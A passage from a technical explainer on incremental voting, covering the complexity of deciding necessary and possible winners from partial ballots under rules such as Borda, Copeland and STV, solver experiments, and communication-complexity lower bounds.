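Chakraborty and colleagues' most useful shortcut is that only a candidate with the highest maximum score can be a necessary winner. If a rival has a higher maximum than c, the rival reaches it in some completion, and c can't match it there. In the example, a has the highest maximum, 8 points, so the centre doesn't need to test anyone else. They also start with the strongest rivals and reject a candidate as soon as one of them catches up.

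In an incremental vote, the centre can reduce computation further by keeping its earlier results. A new answer changes only one voter's ballot, so updating the leads of the candidate under test takes 49 comparisons.

### Maximin and Bucklin

Xia and Conitzer found fast tests for two rules that don't just add up points. Under maximin, a candidate's score is its weakest head-to-head support. So c isn't certain to win alone if some completion gives a rival w at least as much support against every opponent as c has against some opponent v (who may be w). The centre tries every choice of w and v. On each ballot it puts v above c if the answers allow it, then raises w as high as it can.

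These two steps can conflict. If a voter has said that she prefers c to w, then putting v above c also puts v above w, so w loses a supporter against v. Xia and Conitzer showed that the centre should put v above c anyway. Doing so takes one supporter away from c, and w can't lose more than one against any opponent on a single ballot.

Under Bucklin, c isn't certain to win alone if, for some k, a rival w could be in the top k on more than half the ballots while c is in the top k−1 on at most half. The centre checks each k in turn. When a voter prefers c to w, it slides the block as before, and there are up to three possible outcomes:

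- c and w both make their cut-offs
- neither does
- c does and w doesn't

The last of these only helps c, so the centre avoids it where it can. On some ballots it can choose between the other two. Choosing "both" adds one to c's count and one to w's, so the centre only needs to work out how many of these ballots to choose it on, not which ones.

### Rules with no known fast test

For several other rules, Xia and Conitzer proved that the test is coNP-complete. Three of these rules are new to this account:

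- In plurality with runoff, the two candidates with the most first places go through to a second round, and the one that more voters prefer wins.
- In ranked pairs, the centre goes through the head-to-head results from the largest majority to the smallest and fixes each one unless it contradicts those already fixed. The candidate at the top of the resulting order wins.
- A voting tree is a knockout tournament in which each match goes to the candidate that more voters prefer.

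The table covers votes of equal weight with any number of candidates. The last column shows how little can be missing while the test remains hard.

| Rule | Testing whether a candidate is certain to win | Hard even if |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto, k-approval, Borda | Fast | |
| Maximin | Fast | |
| Bucklin | Fast | |
| Plurality with runoff | Fast for a unique winner, coNP-complete for a co-winner | Each ballot has at most 4 unknown pairs |
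| Copeland | coNP-complete | Each ballot has at most 8 unknown pairs |
| Ranked pairs | coNP-complete | Each ballot has at most 8 unknown pairs |
| Voting trees, including balanced ones | coNP-complete | Each ballot has at most 16 unknown pairs |
| STV | coNP-complete | One ballot is missing and the rest are complete |

Each voter's ranking affects c's Borda lead over w independently of the other ballots, but it affects the Copeland scores only if it changes the result of a head-to-head contest, which depends on how everyone else voted.

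Xia and Conitzer's proof uses a puzzle called exact cover. Given a list of items and a collection of groups of three of them, the puzzle is to pick groups that together contain every item exactly once. Deciding whether this is possible is NP-complete.

The proof turns each item into a candidate and each group of three items into a ballot. Two other candidates, w and c, start level on head-to-head wins, and c needs to beat another candidate, d, to finish ahead. On each of these ballots the voter has ranked w above c, and d above the group's three candidates, but hasn't said how the two rankings fit together. If the centre chooses a group by placing c above d on its ballot, w also ends up above that group's three candidates. Each item candidate is beating w by a margin that can survive this once but not twice, so if two chosen groups overlap, w gains an extra win and c can't finish alone in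 first place. So c can win outright only if the chosen groups don't overlap, and it needs enough of them to cover every item. To know whether w is certain of at least a tie, the centre has to work out whether such a set of groups exists.

Each unfinished ballot in this construction has only 15 possible completions. But twenty such ballots have about 3 × 10^23 combinations of completions, and the centre can't settle the ballots one at a time.

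The split result for plurality with runoff comes from ties for a place in the second round. Xia and Conitzer count a candidate as a winner if it wins under at least one way of breaking ties. To show that c isn't certain to win alone, the centre needs only one rival that could reach the runoff and beat one opponent there. It can check this with a standard network-flow method, in which each ballot sends one unit to a candidate the voter might rank first, and each candidate can take a limited number of units. To show that c isn't even certain to share the win, the centre needs a completion in which c loses however ties are broken. If many candidates tie for the second runoff place, c has to lose to every one of them, which makes the test as hard as the covering puzzle. If the tie-break is agreed in advance, the test stays fast because the centre only has to adjust some of the network's limits.

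Even when it is hard to determine whether there is a necessary winner, the centre doesn't have to collect every ranking in full. It can use a simpler test that never stops the vote too early but sometimes stops it later than necessary. The test looks for a Condorcet winner, a candidate that beats every other head to head, because such a candidate always wins under Copeland, ranked pairs and voting trees. Konczak and Lang showed that it is easy to check whether a candidate is certain to be a Condorcet winner. For each rival, more than half the voters must already have put the candidate ahead of that rival. If a candidate passes this test, the centre can stop. If none does, there may still be a necessary winner that the test can't detect, in which case the centre will ask some unnecessary questions.

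These proofs are also about the worst case. They don't establish that the test would be slow in an ordinary election.

### STV with one ballot missing

STV is the hardest rule in the table, because even with every ballot but one, the centre can have no fast way to tell whether it needs the last. Conitzer and Sandholm proved this using Bartholdi and Orlin's 1991 result that deciding whether one missing ballot could make a particular candidate c win under STV is NP-complete.

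Conitzer and Sandholm start with any election of this kind, for example one with ten known ballots, at least one of which has c first. They add a new candidate h, placing h second on one of the ballots that have c first and last on the other nine. They then add ten new ballots with h first. There are now 21 ballots, including the missing one. Since h starts with ten first places, it is sure to reach the final round and needs only one more ballot to win.

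If c is eliminated before the final, the ballot with c first and h second passes to h, which then has eleven votes and wins. If c reaches the final, it gets all ten original ballots, which rank it above h, and the missing voter can give it an eleventh by ranking h last. So h can lose only if the missing ballot can help c outlast all the other original candidates, which is the same as making c win the original election. A fast test of whether h is certain to win would therefore also solve Bartholdi and Orlin's problem.

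The proof depends on ballots that rank every candidate, but in many real elections voters name only a few. Han, Marian and Xia (2023), in *Determining Winners in Elections with Absent Votes*, studied elections in which each ballot can list only up to a fixed number of candidates and stops counting once all of them have been eliminated. If voters name three out of fifty candidates, a missing ballot can take only 117,600 forms, and a computer can run the STV count for each one. The same approach gives a fast algorithm for any fixed number of missing ballots, although two missing ballots allow about seven billion combinations.

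If there is no limit on the number of missing ballots, the problem is hard again. Han and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given candidate can still win under STV is NP-complete in this case, even if each ballot names only two candidates. In their main construction, only two candidates can win, so one is certain to win exactly when the other cannot. Deciding whether a candidate is certain to win is therefore just as hard.

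### Whole ballots and single comparisons

Walsh (2008), in *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation*, found that how the centre asks for votes can determine whether it has a fast test for when to stop. He showed this for knockout tournaments in which votes have different weights, as at a shareholders' meeting. The centre can quickly tell whether the result is certain, however many candidates there are, if it asks each voter for a whole ballot at once, but the same test is coNP-complete for four or more candidates if it asks for rankings piece by piece.

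The test is easier when voters submit whole ballots, because a voter who hasn't answered yet could still have a ranking that agrees with any set of results a knockout can produce. No candidate loses more than once, so the results never form a cycle. To find out who could still win, the centre can work through the tournament one match at a time, counting all the missing ballots for whichever candidate it is checking.

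In Walsh's hard case, A plays B, the winner plays C, and the winner of that match plays D. The answers so far ensure that A would beat C and that D would beat both A and B. This leaves C and D as the only possible winners, and C can win only if B beats A and then loses to C. The voters who will decide these two matches have all said that they prefer A to C, so each of them can rank B above A or C above B, but not both. A voter with a blank ballot could do both by ranking C first, B second and A third.

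In Walsh's election, each of the two matches needs at least half of these voters' total weight, so C can win only if the voters can be split into two groups of equal weight. Deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split this way is an NP-complete problem called number partitioning.

Walsh showed that with three candidates or fewer, the centre only has to check four completions. Without weights, the two kinds of questioning still differ once the number of candidates can grow. Xia and Conitzer's hardness result for voting trees covers piecemeal answers, while the match-by-match method still works for whole ballots.

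Conitzer and Sandholm reported a fast stopping test for Copeland when each ballot is either complete or entirely missing. Walsh cites their paper for the claim that Copeland is also easy with piecemeal answers, but their result doesn't cover that case. Xia and Conitzer later proved that testing for a necessary Copeland winner with piecemeal answers is coNP-complete.

Walsh suggests that a centre might choose whole ballots because they make the computer's task easier. But they also give voters more to do, which defeats much of the purpose of incremental voting. Under Copeland, top-t ballots are a good compromise, because voters can still answer a little at a time and the centre has a fast test.

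### Few candidates and weighted votes

With very few candidates and votes of equal weight, the centre can test for a necessary winner even under STV and Copeland by checking every combination of rankings, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large as candidates are added. Even if the centre counts only how many voters hold each ranking, twenty blank ballots can be filled in 53,130 ways with three candidates, about 960 billion with four, and about 7 × 10^23 with five.

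If votes have different weights, the result also depends on which voter holds which ranking. The test is still easy under scoring rules, because the centre can multiply the lead on each ballot by the voter's weight. But under STV and plurality with runoff, it becomes coNP-complete even with only three candidates.

A proof by Walsh (2007), in *Uncertainty in preference elicitation and aggregation*, shows how this happens. Suppose shareholders are choosing between a small, a medium and a large dividend by STV, and most of the votes are in:

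| Ranking | Shares |
|---|---|
| Medium, large, small | 59 |
| Small, medium, large | 40 |
| Large, medium, small | 40 |
| Not yet voted | 40 |

If the outstanding shares split evenly, 20 for small and 20 for large, then small and large have 60 each and medium drops out with 59. Medium's votes then pass to large, which wins. Now suppose every outstanding holding is an even number of shares and no group of holdings adds up to exactly 20. Then either small or large has at most 58 shares and drops out first. At least 40 of its shares pass to medium, which wins with 99 or more out of 179.

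So medium is certain to win unless the outstanding holdings can be divided into two equal halves. If the holdings are 14, 10, 10 and 6 shares, medium could still lose, because 14 + 6 = 10 + 10. No equal split exists for 18, 12, 6 and 4, so the centre can stop. With many shareholders, this is number partitioning again, which is hard only when the numbers are extremely large. Otherwise the centre can list every total that some group of shareholders could reach, and a computer could still do this with a few million shares outstanding.

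The shareholders' preferences in this example are single-peaked, meaning that the options have a natural order and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. If the centre knows that preferences have this form, it can quickly test for a necessary winner under some rules for which the test is otherwise hard. With an odd number of equally weighted voters, the median of their favourites is always a Condorcet winner, so it wins under Copeland, ranked pairs and voting trees. The centre only needs to find the earliest and latest options in the order that could still be each voter's favourite. If the median of the earliest options is the same as the median of the latest, that option is certain to win.

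For example, suppose three colleagues are choosing an hour for a meeting. The first colleague's favourite could be nine or ten o'clock, the second's is ten, and the third's could be any hour from eleven to one. The earliest possible favourites are nine, ten and eleven, and the latest are ten, ten and one. The median is ten in both cases, so the centre can stop. Under STV, however, the dividend vote remains hard to settle even if every outstanding shareholder's ranking is single-peaked.

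## Computing the full set of possible winners

The centre can test for a necessary winner one rival at a time. To show that a candidate c can still win, it needs a single completion in which no rival is ahead of c. This is harder because every ballot awards a fixed number of points, so a point the centre takes from one rival goes to another candidate, which may then overtake c. In the earlier three-ballot example, c could draw level with either of the two leaders, but not with both in the same completion.

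Konczak and Lang wrongly claimed that, for every scoring rule, comparing a candidate with each rival separately is enough to determine whether that candidate is a possible winner. Xia and Conitzer proved that this problem is NP-complete for Borda and for k-approval when k is at least 2.

With some scoring rules, the centre can't assume that the candidate it is testing should go as high as possible on each ballot. Kenig (2018), in *The Complexity of the Possible Winner Problem over Partitioned Preferences*, gives an example with 3 points for first place, 1 for second, 1 for third and 0 for last. Two voters rank a, b, c, d in that order and two rank b, a, c, d, so a and b have 8 points each. A fifth voter has said only that she prefers b to a. If she ranks a second, the highest place it can take, b is first and wins by 11 points to 9. But if she ranks c first, b second and a third, a still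 gets 1 point while b gets 1 instead of 3, so they tie for the win on 9 points.

This can't happen under Borda. Moving c up one place gives it one more point, and no rival can gain more than one point from the same move. The centre can therefore fix c in its best place on every ballot, though arranging the other candidates is still hard.

A fast method for finding possible winners would also give the centre a fast stopping test. As Xia and Conitzer point out, w is certain to win alone exactly when no other candidate could win or tie, so the centre could test for this by checking every other candidate. But a fast stopping test doesn't guarantee a fast method for finding possible winners. Borda has a fast test for necessary winners, but nobody has found one for possible winners.

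### A puzzle inside a Borda election

Xia and Conitzer's proof for Borda also uses exact cover, the problem of choosing groups of three that together contain every item exactly once. As before, items become candidates and groups become ballots, but here the position of one strong rival, w, is not fixed on those ballots.

Suppose there are six items, numbered 1 to 6, and three groups: {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}. On the ballot for {1, 2, 3}, the voter has ranked items 1, 2 and 3 in that order, followed by a weak candidate d. She hasn't said where candidate w belongs among these four, so w could take any position. The other two ballots have the same form, and everything else in the election is settled.

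When w is at the top of the open section on all three ballots, w leads c by 8 points, and c leads each item by 1 point. For c to tie for first place, w has to lose 8 points. Each time w moves down past a candidate, w loses a point and that candidate gains one. An item can gain one point and tie with c, but if it gains two it beats c.

So w can lose at most 6 points by moving below items, one for each item. The other 2 points have to come from moving below d, which requires w to move below all three items on the same ballot. This must happen on two ballots whose groups don't overlap. Here the groups {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} work. If the centre chose {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} instead, item 3 would gain two points and beat c.

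The same argument works for any number of items, as long as w's lead over c is four points for every three items. To find out whether c could win, the centre has to determine whether the puzzle has a solution. Comparing c with each rival separately doesn't help, because c beats w if w is at the bottom of every open section, and c beats every item if w is at the top of every open section.

The proof sets the candidates' starting scores by adding blocks of complete ballots. In each block, every candidate takes each place once, so they all receive the same score. Swapping two adjacent candidates on one ballot then moves a single point from one to the other.

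Each unfinished ballot has only four undecided pairs (w against each of the three items and against d), so the problem is hard even when every ballot is nearly complete.

### How little has to be missing

Dey and Misra (2016), in *On the Exact Amount of Missing Information*, found exactly how many undecided pairs per ballot make the problem hard, which for Borda is two. A ballot with fifty meeting times has 1,225 pairs, so the centre could know 1,223 of them from every voter and still have no fast way to tell which times could win.

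Possible winners are easy to compute under Borda when each ballot has one undecided pair. The two candidates must be next to each other in the ranking, so the ballot leaves open only which of them gets one extra point. The centre can use a network-flow method to look for a way to hand out these points so that no rival passes c.

If the gaps between scores are uneven, a single undecided pair per ballot is enough to make the problem hard. The Formula 1 points system, for example, gives 25 points for first place, 18 for second and 15 for third. Under such a rule, a swap at the top of one ballot moves more points than a swap further down another, so the centre can't treat all swaps as equal.

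### Which scoring rules are easy

The full classification covers pure scoring rules, where the list of points for m candidates comes from inserting one more score into the list for m−1. All commonly used scoring rules are pure. Betzler and Dorn (2009), in *Towards a Dichotomy for the Possible Winner Problem in Elections*, showed that the problem is easy for plurality and veto and NP-complete for every other pure rule except one, which they left open. Baumeister and Rothe (2011), in *Taking the Final Step to a Full Dichotomy*, proved that the problem is NP-complete for that rule too.

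Plurality is easy because only the first place on each ballot matters. If Tuesday could be first on at most six of the twenty colleagues' ballots, the centre puts it first on all six. For each of the other fourteen, it lists the times that the voter might rank first. Tuesday is a possible co-winner if the centre can assign those fourteen first places so that no rival gets more than six. Finding such an assignment is another network-flow problem. For veto, the centre works out how many last places each rival needs so that it no longer beats c, and assigns them in the same way.

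With two scoring places, whether one candidate gets a point can depend on whether another does. If a voter prefers Monday to Friday, then under 2-approval she can give Friday a point only if she also gives Monday one. Under the opposite rule, in which each voter rejects two candidates, she can reject Monday only if she also rejects Friday. Betzler and Dorn combined many such conditions to construct computationally hard instances of the problem from ballots that give each candidate either one point or zero.

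The exact-cover proof also had to be extended to rules with uneven scores, under which an item might gain more on one ballot than on another. The extended proof uses three ballots for each group and rotates the three items across them, so that each item gains the same total. Extra candidates ensure that w moves down on all three ballots or on none.

The rule that they left open gives 2 points for first place, 0 for last and 1 for everything in between. It is the sum of plurality and veto, each of which is easy alone. Baumeister and Rothe's proof sets the scores so that certain candidates can be ranked first on one ballot only if they are ranked last on another. Moving one candidate then forces a move on the next ballot, and so on, so one choice can settle a whole series of ballots.

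### Comparison with counting complete ballots

The table compares the three tasks for n voters and m candidates, with votes of equal weight. The last column also gives the smallest number of undecided pairs per ballot at which the problem is hard, if Dey and Misra determined it.

| Rule | Counting a complete profile | Necessary winner | Possible winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto | n names | Fast | Fast |
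| Range voting | n × m scores | Fast | Fast |
| k-approval, k fixed at 2 or more | n × k names | Fast | NP-complete (4 pairs) |
| Borda | n × m scores | Fast | NP-complete (2 pairs) |
| Bucklin | Up to n × m names | Fast | NP-complete (2 pairs) |
| Maximin | n × m(m−1)/2 comparisons | Fast | NP-complete (2 pairs) |
| Copeland, half a point for a draw | n × m(m−1)/2 comparisons | coNP-complete | NP-complete (1 pair) |
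| Plurality with runoff | n names, then n comparisons | Fast for a unique winner, coNP-complete for a co-winner | NP-complete for a unique winner, fast for a co-winner |
| Voting trees | n × (m−1) comparisons | coNP-complete | NP-complete |
| Ranked pairs | n × m(m−1)/2 comparisons, then sorting the results | coNP-complete | NP-complete |
| STV | Up to n × (m−1) top names | coNP-complete | NP-complete (one ballot missing) |

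Counting complete ballots is fast under every rule in the table, if STV and ranked pairs have an agreed order for breaking ties. Csar, Lackner and Pichler (2018) note in *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* that without such an order, deciding whether c wins under some way of breaking ties is NP-hard, even when every ballot is complete.

Finding a necessary winner under a scoring rule takes moderately more work than counting the votes. Under Borda, testing one of the fifty meeting times takes about as many steps as the whole count. Finding the possible winners is a different kind of task for every rule in the table except plurality, veto, range voting and one version of plurality with runoff. The centre has to find a completion in which c wins, or show that none exists, though a completion is easy to check once found.

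The two halves of the runoff row mirror each other because a candidate is certain to win alone exactly when no rival could be a co-winner.

Plurality no longer has fast tests when the group chooses several winners. *The Complexity of Determining the Necessary and Possible Top-k Winners* (2020) shows that when the k highest-scoring candidates win and k can be any number, the possible-winner problem is NP-complete and the necessary-winner problem is coNP-complete. A candidate needs to finish ahead of all but k−1 rivals, so the centre also has to work out which rivals to keep below that candidate.

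### Tiers and partial lists

These hardness results apply when the gaps in a ballot can be anywhere, but real ballots often have a simpler form. On a site with star ratings, for example, each voter sorts the candidates into tiers. The centre knows that she prefers every five-star candidate to every four-star one, but doesn't know her order within a tier. Kenig calls these partitioned preferences and showed that, with them, the possible winners under k-approval can be found in polynomial time.

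Suppose a voter has given five stars to one meeting time, four stars to three others and fewer to the rest. Under 2-approval, the five-star time gets one point and one of the four-star times gets the other. The centre can choose which one, because the ballot doesn't rank candidates within a tier. It can safely put candidate c at the top of its tier on every ballot. It must then choose which rivals miss out on points so that none scores more than c, which it can do using network flow.

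Tiers also make the problem easy for the 2, 1, …, 1, 0 rule. But Kenig proved that even with tiers, it is NP-complete for rules that use four or more different scores, such as Borda, and for most rules that use three. She left one family of three-score rules open.

Voters may instead rank only the candidates they know. Someone who has seen eight of a year's films can put those eight in order, but a film she hasn't seen might belong anywhere among them. Chakraborty and Kolaitis (2020), in *The Complexity of Possible Winners on Partial Chains*, found that with such ballots the problem remains NP-complete for every pure scoring rule except plurality and veto, even if each ballot leaves out at most two candidates. A missing candidate can go near the top and push several others down a place, or go to the bottom and leave them where they were, much as w does in the exact-cover proof.

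### Missing ballots and late candidates

When some voters have sent in complete rankings and the others have sent nothing, the centre needs to determine whether the remaining voters, whatever their motives, could fill in their ballots so that c wins. A coalition of strategic voters that knows everyone else's ballots faces the same problem when it works out whether it can make c win. Researchers had studied the coalition's problem in the hope that manipulation would be too hard to compute, which would discourage it, and their results also apply to the centre's problem.

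If one Borda ballot is missing, the centre can easily find the best completion for c by putting c first and ranking the rivals from the lowest current score to the highest, so that the strongest rival gets the fewest points. With two missing ballots, deciding whether c can win is NP-complete, a result Baumeister and Rothe credit to two independent teams. Xia and Conitzer list similar results for two missing ballots under maximin and most versions of Copeland, and for one missing ballot under ranked pairs.

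The Borda result also applies to the round-by-round protocol. A missing ballot is a top-t ballot with t = 0, and a complete ballot is a top-t ballot with every place filled, so listing the possible winners exactly is hard even with top-t ballots if voters can be at different stages. Under k-approval, Kenig's method also handles missing ballots, because a blank ballot is a single tier.

Rankings can also be incomplete because new candidates are added after some people have voted. Baumeister and Rothe describe a committee that votes on dates for its next meeting. Some members vote and leave on holiday, and then more dates become possible. The centre has those members' full rankings of the original dates, but not where they would place the new ones.

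Under Borda, the centre can easily tell which of the original dates could still win. To test a date c, it places all the new dates directly below c on every ballot. This puts c as far ahead as possible of every date it already beat on that ballot, and leaves its distance behind the others unchanged. The new dates can't overtake c because they are below it on every ballot. This completion is therefore the best one for c against every rival at once. In the general problem, there may be no such completion.

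According to Xia and Conitzer's survey of this work, the question is also easy for Bucklin, and for k-approval if k is at most 2 or there are at most two new candidates. It is NP-complete for maximin and Copeland, and for k-approval if k and the number of new candidates are both at least 3.

### Voters with a known range of positions

Sometimes the centre knows roughly where voters stand on an issue but not how they compare particular candidates. In the spatial model, each candidate has a position on one or more issues, and each voter ranks the candidates by how close they are to her ideal position. In *Spatial Voting with Incomplete Voter Information*, Imber, Israel and colleagues (2023) studied the case where the centre knows the candidates' positions exactly but knows only a range for each voter's position on each issue.

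Suppose a meeting could start at one, two or three o'clock, and a colleague's ideal time is somewhere between one and three. She might prefer any of the three times to any other, so a partial ranking would be empty and allow all six orders. But two o'clock can't be her last choice, so only four of those orders are possible.

The reduction in possible rankings grows quickly with the number of candidates. When voters and candidates are placed on a single line, a voter's ranking changes only where her position crosses the midpoint between two candidates. Fifty candidates have at most 1,225 midpoints, so she can have at most 1,226 rankings instead of about 3 × 10^64. With any fixed number of issues, the centre can list every ranking that each voter might hold and find candidate c's smallest lead over each rival. This gives a fast test for necessary winners under every scoring rule.

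Finding possible winners is sometimes easier than it is with partial rankings. Imber and colleagues found fast methods for k-approval and a few other rules when there is only one issue. With two or more issues, the problem stays easy for plurality and veto but is NP-complete for k-approval when k is at least 3. If voters can instead approve every candidate within a given distance, the problem is NP-complete even with one issue.

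*Finding Possible Winners in Spatial Voting with Incomplete Information* (Shachnai, Shavitt and Wiese, 2025) extends the single-issue results to every rule that gives points only to a fixed number of top places. The Eurovision Song Contest uses such a rule, with 12 points for first place, 10 for second and then 8 down to 1. The method turns the election into a scheduling problem. On a line, the candidates who get points from a voter are always next to each other, so the method treats each candidate as an hour and each voter as a job that takes several consecutive hours. The points a voter gives a candidate are the number of machines the job uses in that hour. Candidate c can win if the centre can schedule all the jobs without any hour using more machines than c has points.

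Borda gives points to almost every place, so this method doesn't cover it when the number of candidates can grow. Shachnai and colleagues also proved that with weighted votes, the problem is NP-complete under Borda on a line with only four candidates.

The table brings together the results for possible winners with votes of equal weight.

| What the centre knows about each voter | Plurality, veto | 2-approval | Borda |
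|---|---|---|---|
| Any set of comparisons | Fast | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| A ranking of some candidates, nothing about the rest | Fast | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Tiers, with no order inside them | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| The whole ranking or nothing | Fast | Fast | NP-complete from two missing ballots |
| A full ranking of the original candidates but not the new ones | Fast | Fast | Fast |
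| A range of positions on a line | Fast | Fast | Not covered by these results |

### How long it takes in practice

Chakraborty and colleagues tested how well a centre can find possible winners with a general-purpose solver, a program that searches for whole numbers satisfying a list of linear conditions. They use one yes-or-no variable for each combination of voter, candidate and place. The conditions require that, in each voter's ranking, every candidate takes one place and every place has one candidate. They also require that the rankings match the voters' answers and that no rival scores more than c.

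Twenty colleagues and fifty times would need 50,000 variables. The researchers' largest elections, with 10,000 voters and 25 candidates, would need over six million. They found that such programs were often too large to load or too slow to solve, so they used the solver only as the last of three stages:

1. The centre works out each candidate's maximum score. The candidate with the highest maximum is a possible winner, because no rival can beat it when it reaches that score. A candidate whose maximum is below the average score of all candidates can't win, and neither can one that some rival beats in every completion.
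2. For each candidate still in doubt, the centre tries to build a completion in which it wins. It places the candidate well on every ballot and then puts its strongest rivals as low as it can.
3. If that fails, the centre runs the solver.

The researchers generated 75 elections for each rule, with 25 candidates and between 10 and 10,000 voters, and stopped any calculation after 2,000 seconds. Under 2-approval, 13 of the 75 elections needed the solver, which solved each in less than 148 seconds. Under Borda, only 9 needed it, but 6 of those reached the time limit. The other three took 6, 15 and 381 seconds. All the Borda elections that didn't need the solver finished in under 53 seconds, and half of them took less than 2.5 seconds.

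In a second set, with 10,000 voters and between 5 and 25 candidates, the solver ran out of time on all four Borda elections that needed it. Plurality, which has a fast method, usually took less than half a second.

The team also used two sets of real preferences. One came from 5,456 people's ratings of up to 24 kinds of travel attraction, and the other from 228 people's pairwise choices among eight desserts. The centre found all the possible winners in under 23 seconds without running the solver.

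These results are encouraging for small elections, but an incremental vote may need the solver more often than the averages suggest. In 10,000 generated Borda elections with 10 candidates and 100 voters, the first two stages were enough 91.6% of the time. They were always enough when the centre knew few of the voters' comparisons. The solver was needed mainly when the centre knew a moderate share of the comparisons and the voters largely agreed, or when it knew many and the voters did not largely agree. A centre that asks one question at a time will meet those conditions before it reaches a result.

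The other two tasks are manageable at much larger sizes. Chakraborty and colleagues found the necessary winners among 200 candidates and 10,000 voters in a minute or less. Csar and colleagues used a computer cluster to count complete rankings of up to 18,400 songs in minutes under the Schulze method, which compares chains of head-to-head victories.

### What the centre needs to know

As in the round-by-round protocol, the centre does not need the exact set of possible winners to stop on time, because stopping depends only on the necessary-winner test. It can also drop candidates safely as long as it keeps every candidate that could still win. Otherwise, it could stop asking about the real winner.

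For scoring rules, the centre uses the sliding-block test to drop any candidate x if the same rival is ahead of x in every completion. The remaining list includes every candidate that could win or tie, because no rival is ahead of such a candidate in a completion where it wins or ties.

This list shrinks to one candidate, w, exactly when w is certain to win alone. If w is certain to win alone, it is ahead of every other candidate in every completion, so all the others are dropped. Conversely, suppose only w is left. Each dropped candidate has a rival that is always ahead of it. If that rival was also dropped, another candidate is always ahead of both. Repeating this step must eventually lead to w, the only candidate not dropped, so w is always ahead of every other candidate.

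The exact set is more useful when people act on the list during the vote, as in a date-finding poll. In such a poll, the centre could run the three stages above with a time limit and release the dates it has shown can't win. It should keep any date that is still unresolved when time runs out, because failing to find a completion in which a date wins doesn't prove that none exists.

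## Proven limits on how few questions can suffice

Even a centre that stops as soon as the winner is certain may have to ask many questions, because in some elections the winner remains uncertain until voters have revealed most of their preferences. Researchers measure this with communication complexity, the number of bits that voters must send in the worst case under the best possible protocol. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question or choose between two candidates, while naming one of fifty meeting times takes six.

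The measure excludes the centre's own messages and computing time. De Panafieu, Durand and Lang (2026) warn in *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* that voters may give up if the centre asks too much of them.

*Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2004) gives a protocol for each of the common rules and a lower bound on the bits any protocol needs. For every rule except STV and maximin, the protocol's bit count and the lower bound grow at the same rate. The table shows these rates for n voters and m candidates, with the STV rate that de Panafieu and colleagues later established. The last column gives the most bits that the method described can take with twenty colleagues and fifty times.

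| Rule | Bits in the worst case grow with | A method that achieves this | 20 voters, 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | n log m | Each voter names a favourite | 120 |
| Plurality with runoff | n log m | The same, then a choice between the two finalists | 140 |
| STV | n (log m)² | Voters name a new favourite when the old one drops out | 336 |
| Voting trees | n m | Each voter gives one answer per match | 980 |
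| Approval | n m | Each voter says yes or no to every candidate | 1,000 |
| Bucklin | n m | The centre narrows down the winning rank by halves | About 2,000 |
| Borda, Copeland, ranked pairs | n m log m | Each voter gives a full ranking | 4,300 |
| Maximin | At most n m log m | Each voter gives a full ranking | 4,300 |

(Under approval voting, each voter approves as many candidates as she likes, and the candidate with the most approvals wins.)

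For Bucklin, the centre first asks each voter which times are in her top 25. If more than half the voters include the same time, the winning rank is 25 or better, and the centre next asks each voter which of those 25 times are in her top 12. Otherwise it asks about the times in her lower half. Each step roughly halves the number of times to ask about, so the process takes roughly 100 yes-or-no answers per voter, compared with 215 for a full ranking.

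### Why the centre can't skip some answers

Conitzer and Sandholm proved their lower bounds with fooling sets. A fooling set is a collection of complete profiles that all have the same winner, but any two of them can be mixed, by taking each voter's ranking from one or the other, to produce a different winner.

Suppose two voters rank three candidates under Borda, with ties broken in the order a, b, c.

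| Profile | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Points for a, b, c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | a b c | c b a | 2, 2, 2 | a |
| Q | b a c | c a b | 2, 2, 2 | a |
| Voter 1 from Q, voter 2 from P | b a c | c b a | 1, 3, 2 | b |

If a protocol asks the same questions and gets the same answers under P and Q, then voters 1 and 2 each give the same answers with either of their two rankings. The mixed profile in the last row is therefore also a completion of those answers. Since b wins in that profile, a is not a necessary winner and the centre can't stop. Any protocol with exact stopping must therefore get different answers from P and Q.

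In both profiles, voter 2's ranking is the reverse of voter 1's. There are six such profiles, one for each ranking that voter 1 could have. For any two of them, combining voter 1's ranking from one with voter 2's ranking from the other can produce a profile in which candidate a loses. The centre therefore needs a different sequence of answers for each of the six. Two bits allow only four sequences, so the centre needs at least three bits in the worst case.

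The same construction works for the twenty colleagues if they form ten pairs and the two people in each pair rank the fifty times in opposite orders. Every time then gets the same score, and the tie-break decides the winner. One person in each pair can have any of the 50! rankings, which fixes the other's, so there are (50!)^10 such profiles, and telling them apart takes more than 2,140 bits. Twenty full rankings take about twice as many, so under Borda no protocol can guarantee this group a saving of much more than half the bits.

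Conitzer and Sandholm's lower bounds also hold for nondeterministic protocols, in which someone who has seen every ballot writes out a proof of the result and the voters only check it. Even the shortest such proof can be as long as the bound, so finding the right questions is only part of the difficulty.

### The gap for STV

Under STV, the centre can avoid many questions by running the count while it collects the votes. Each voter first names a favourite. When a candidate is eliminated, only that candidate's current supporters name a new favourite among those left.

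Endriss (2010), in *Information and Communication in Voting*, explains why this takes so few answers. The candidate with the fewest first places has at most the average number, so when j candidates remain, at most n/j voters have to answer again. Over all the rounds, voters give at most about n ln m further names, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each name takes about log m bits.

When twenty colleagues choose among fifty times, at least thirty of the times start with no first-place votes and are eliminated without anyone having to answer. After that, each round requires answers from at most one voter at first and at most six by the end. In total, the colleagues give at most 56 names, compared with 980 for full rankings. The centre also doesn't need the stopping test, which is hard under STV, because it only has to carry out the count.

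Conitzer and Sandholm could prove only that STV needs at least n log m bits, which left open the possibility of a much better protocol. De Panafieu and colleagues ruled this out in 2026 with a new fooling set. (They call the rule instant-runoff voting, a common name for STV with one winner.) Their smallest case has six voters and three candidates:

- Voters 1 and 2: a, c, b
- Voters 3 and 4: b, c, a
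- Voter 5: c, a, b
- Voter 6: c, b, a

Each candidate has two first places. If c loses the tie, its votes split evenly, leaving a and b with three each. If b loses the next tie, a wins. If voters 4 and 5 exchange rankings, the election contains the same six rankings, so a still wins. But a mixture of the two profiles can give both of these voters the ranking c, a, b. Candidate b then has one first place and drops out, its vote passes to c, and c beats a by four votes to two.

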